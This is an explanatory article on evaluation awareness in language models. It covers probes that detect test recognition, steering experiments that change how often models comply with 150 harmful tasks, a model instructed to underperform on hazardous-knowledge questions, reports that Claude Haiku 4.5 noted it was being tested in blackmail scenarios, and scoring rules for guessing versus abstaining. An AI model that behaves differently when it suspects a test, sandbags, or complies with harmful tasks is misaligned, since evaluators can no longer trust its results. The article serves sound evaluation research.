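Asking a model whether a transcript is a test prompts it to consider that possibility. It might classify the transcript correctly when asked but never have considered this while doing the task. AUROC stays the same if the question makes the model equally more suspicious of every transcript, since the ranking doesn't change, but it can shift if the model becomes more suspicious of ambiguous ones in particular. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound on how well models would recognise tests without being asked.

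Researchers can use a probe to look for evaluation awareness without asking the model. Like Anthropic's signature of grader awareness, a probe measures how far a model's internal activity lies in a certain direction, here from real use towards testing. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built several probes for Llama 3.3 70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. The one they relied on had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based only on prompt length. The probe classified every prompt in a deception test about insider trading as test-like, but only 37% of those in another deception test, whose prompts were short and closer to real situations.

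A probe that separates two collections of prompts may still fail to show whether a model recognised a particular prompt. Donnelly and colleagues tested ten probes and two other ways of reading internal activity against their § symbol, and none reliably predicted whether the symbol would appear.

The simplest method is to look for signs in a model's replies that it recognizes the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open models 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, and sampled three replies per prompt from each model. Another model scored each reply from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0.

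The models may still have often recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. But a prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test in its reply. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was lower than the best result from random directions.

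Models can become better at recognising tests while mentioning them less often in their writing. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it was being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A developer who tracked only unprompted mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness was declining.

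### What happened when researchers altered the signal

If recognising a test affects how models behave, strengthening or weakening the internal signal for it should change their answers. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, tried this on three open models. They trained a probe on passages where a model had written about being tested, then edited the model's weights to strengthen or weaken the signal the probe found. The edits changed the models' written reasoning as intended. For example, the share of QwQ-32B's replies that mentioned an evaluation rose from 18% to 58% after strengthening the signal and fell below 1% after weakening it.

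The researchers then gave the models a simple tool and asked them to carry out 150 harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript from Stanford University. The table shows how often the models complied.

| Model | Signal weakened | Unaltered | Signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

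Strengthening the signal made two models comply more. Weakening it doubled how often Qwen3 complied, which suggests that suspicion of a test had been helping Qwen3 refuse. But strengthening the signal also raised Qwen3's compliance, so some of the change may come from disturbing the model. On longer written answers, the edits made no significant difference to compliance.

Nayan and colleagues checked for that kind of disturbance. They altered the activity of Llama 3.1 8B along a similar direction in three layers at once. Harmful requests succeeded 7.5 percentage points more often when they pushed the activity towards "evaluation" and 7.5 points less often when they pushed it towards "deployment". Random changes of the same size had no such effect.

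Other attempts produced weaker evidence. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Altering activity along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. They also tried 15 labelled patterns of activity, and the best recovered about 25%. But a pattern associated with Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%, so the recoveries may have had little to do with awareness of tests. Heidari and colleagues made models write about evaluation more often but didn't score whether the answers became more honest.

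The signal can affect answers, but the direction of the effect varies from model to model. One plausible reason is that a model can recognise a test without knowing what the examiner rewards. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that a model might comply to please the examiner or because it treats a test as having no consequences. A model that expected the examiner to reward refusals would refuse instead. None of these experiments measured abstention, so they give no reason to assume that a model will guess more when it recognises a test.

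### Knowledge and willingness to guess

A test score can mislead even when the model is unaware that it is being tested. Suppose model A can reliably answer 50 of 100 questions. It guesses on the other 50 and gets 10 of those right, for a total of 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B can reliably answer 55 questions and abstains on the rest, so its accuracy is lower than model A's even though it can reliably answer more questions.

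| Error penalty L | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 0.125 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 55 |
| 1 | 20 | 55 |
| 3 | −60 | 55 |

A leads B by five points on accuracy. The replies are the same in every row, but B leads if each error loses more than an eighth of a point, and it leads by 35 points if each error loses a full point.

Formula scoring deducts a quarter of a point for each wrong answer on five-option questions. With that penalty, A's score equals the number of answers it knows. On questions without options, nobody knows in advance how often a model's guesses will succeed, so no standard penalty removes their effect.

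Stating the rule would help because B could then guess too. Under number-right scoring, if B guessed as accurately as A, it would gain another 9 points and win by 64 to 60. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, A should stop guessing, and B would win by 55 to 50. If both models follow the rule, the one that knows more scores higher under both scoring methods. GPT-5-mini similarly overtook o4-mini on SimpleQA once the prompt told both models never to abstain.

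Evaluation awareness adds a different problem, because a model that recognises a test may guess more or less often than it does elsewhere. If A guesses only when it recognises an exam, its 40 errors overstate how often it misleads ordinary users. If a model abstains only when it suspects that someone is checking its honesty, its test results overstate its honesty. No choice of penalty can correct for this, because the model's replies outside the test would be different.

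Anthropic did not publish full results from a set of tests in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could commit blackmail or attempt murder. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model often wrote that it was being tested, so the company didn't trust the model's behaviour in the tests to represent what it would do in real situations.

### Better ways to test

The easiest improvement is to publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Readers can then apply whatever penalty suits their purpose, as in the table above. But applying a penalty afterwards only rescores decisions that the model made without knowing the penalty.

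Kalai and colleagues would state the grading rule in the prompt. This is fairer to a cautious model because it no longer loses marks for failing to guess what the examiner wants. As Moon argues, more abstention doesn't show that a model followed the threshold, so evaluators should also report whether its decisions change with the threshold and which questions it chooses to answer. That requires testing with several stated penalties, which multiplies the number of replies to collect. The cost is manageable for short questions. Kalai and colleagues spent about $2,800 on their experiment with four frontier models, including the extra calls for their consistency check.

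Evaluators could also change the grader without telling the model. If the model sees nothing different, its answers shouldn't change, so this alone amounts to rescoring the same replies. It could still discourage developers from tuning a model to one familiar rule. But a model could then act as if every error carried the average penalty, as Mohamadi and colleagues' model nearly did even when it was told each penalty. If errors were equally likely to lose nothing or nine points, such a model would answer whenever it was more than about 82% sure.

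To find out whether models infer a grading rule, researchers would have to leave a clue outside the instructions, such as a scoring script in the model's working folder. They could then change the script's penalty for wrong answers and compare the model's responses. No published experiment seems to have tested guessing this way. The results would need careful interpretation, because a model might take the script as a sign of what the user wants.

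All these remedies share a weakness, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that follows a 90% threshold perfectly when told to may still invent a drug dose for a nurse who doesn't state a threshold. Results on questions without a stated rule are therefore a better guide to what most users will get, while results on questions with stated penalties show whether a model can adjust when asked.

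In ordinary use, a model also has to infer how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity of a lift. A good assistant should be more careful about the lift. This is much the same skill as inferring an unstated scoring rule, except that the model has to consider the harm to the person asking instead of the points a grader would deduct. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests without a stated rule could measure this skill by giving each question a penalty that suits its context, though people may disagree about how serious each mistake would be.

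Such a test should also check whether the model is responding to the stakes or to signs of an exam. Nayan and colleagues recommend giving models pairs of prompts with the same meaning, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use. Evaluators could ask about the lift in both forms, with high and low stakes and no mention of points. A model that responds to the consequences of a mistake should abstain more when the stakes are high, in both forms. If it does so only when the question looks like a benchmark, its caution in the test poorly predicts how it will answer someone who is about to use the lift.
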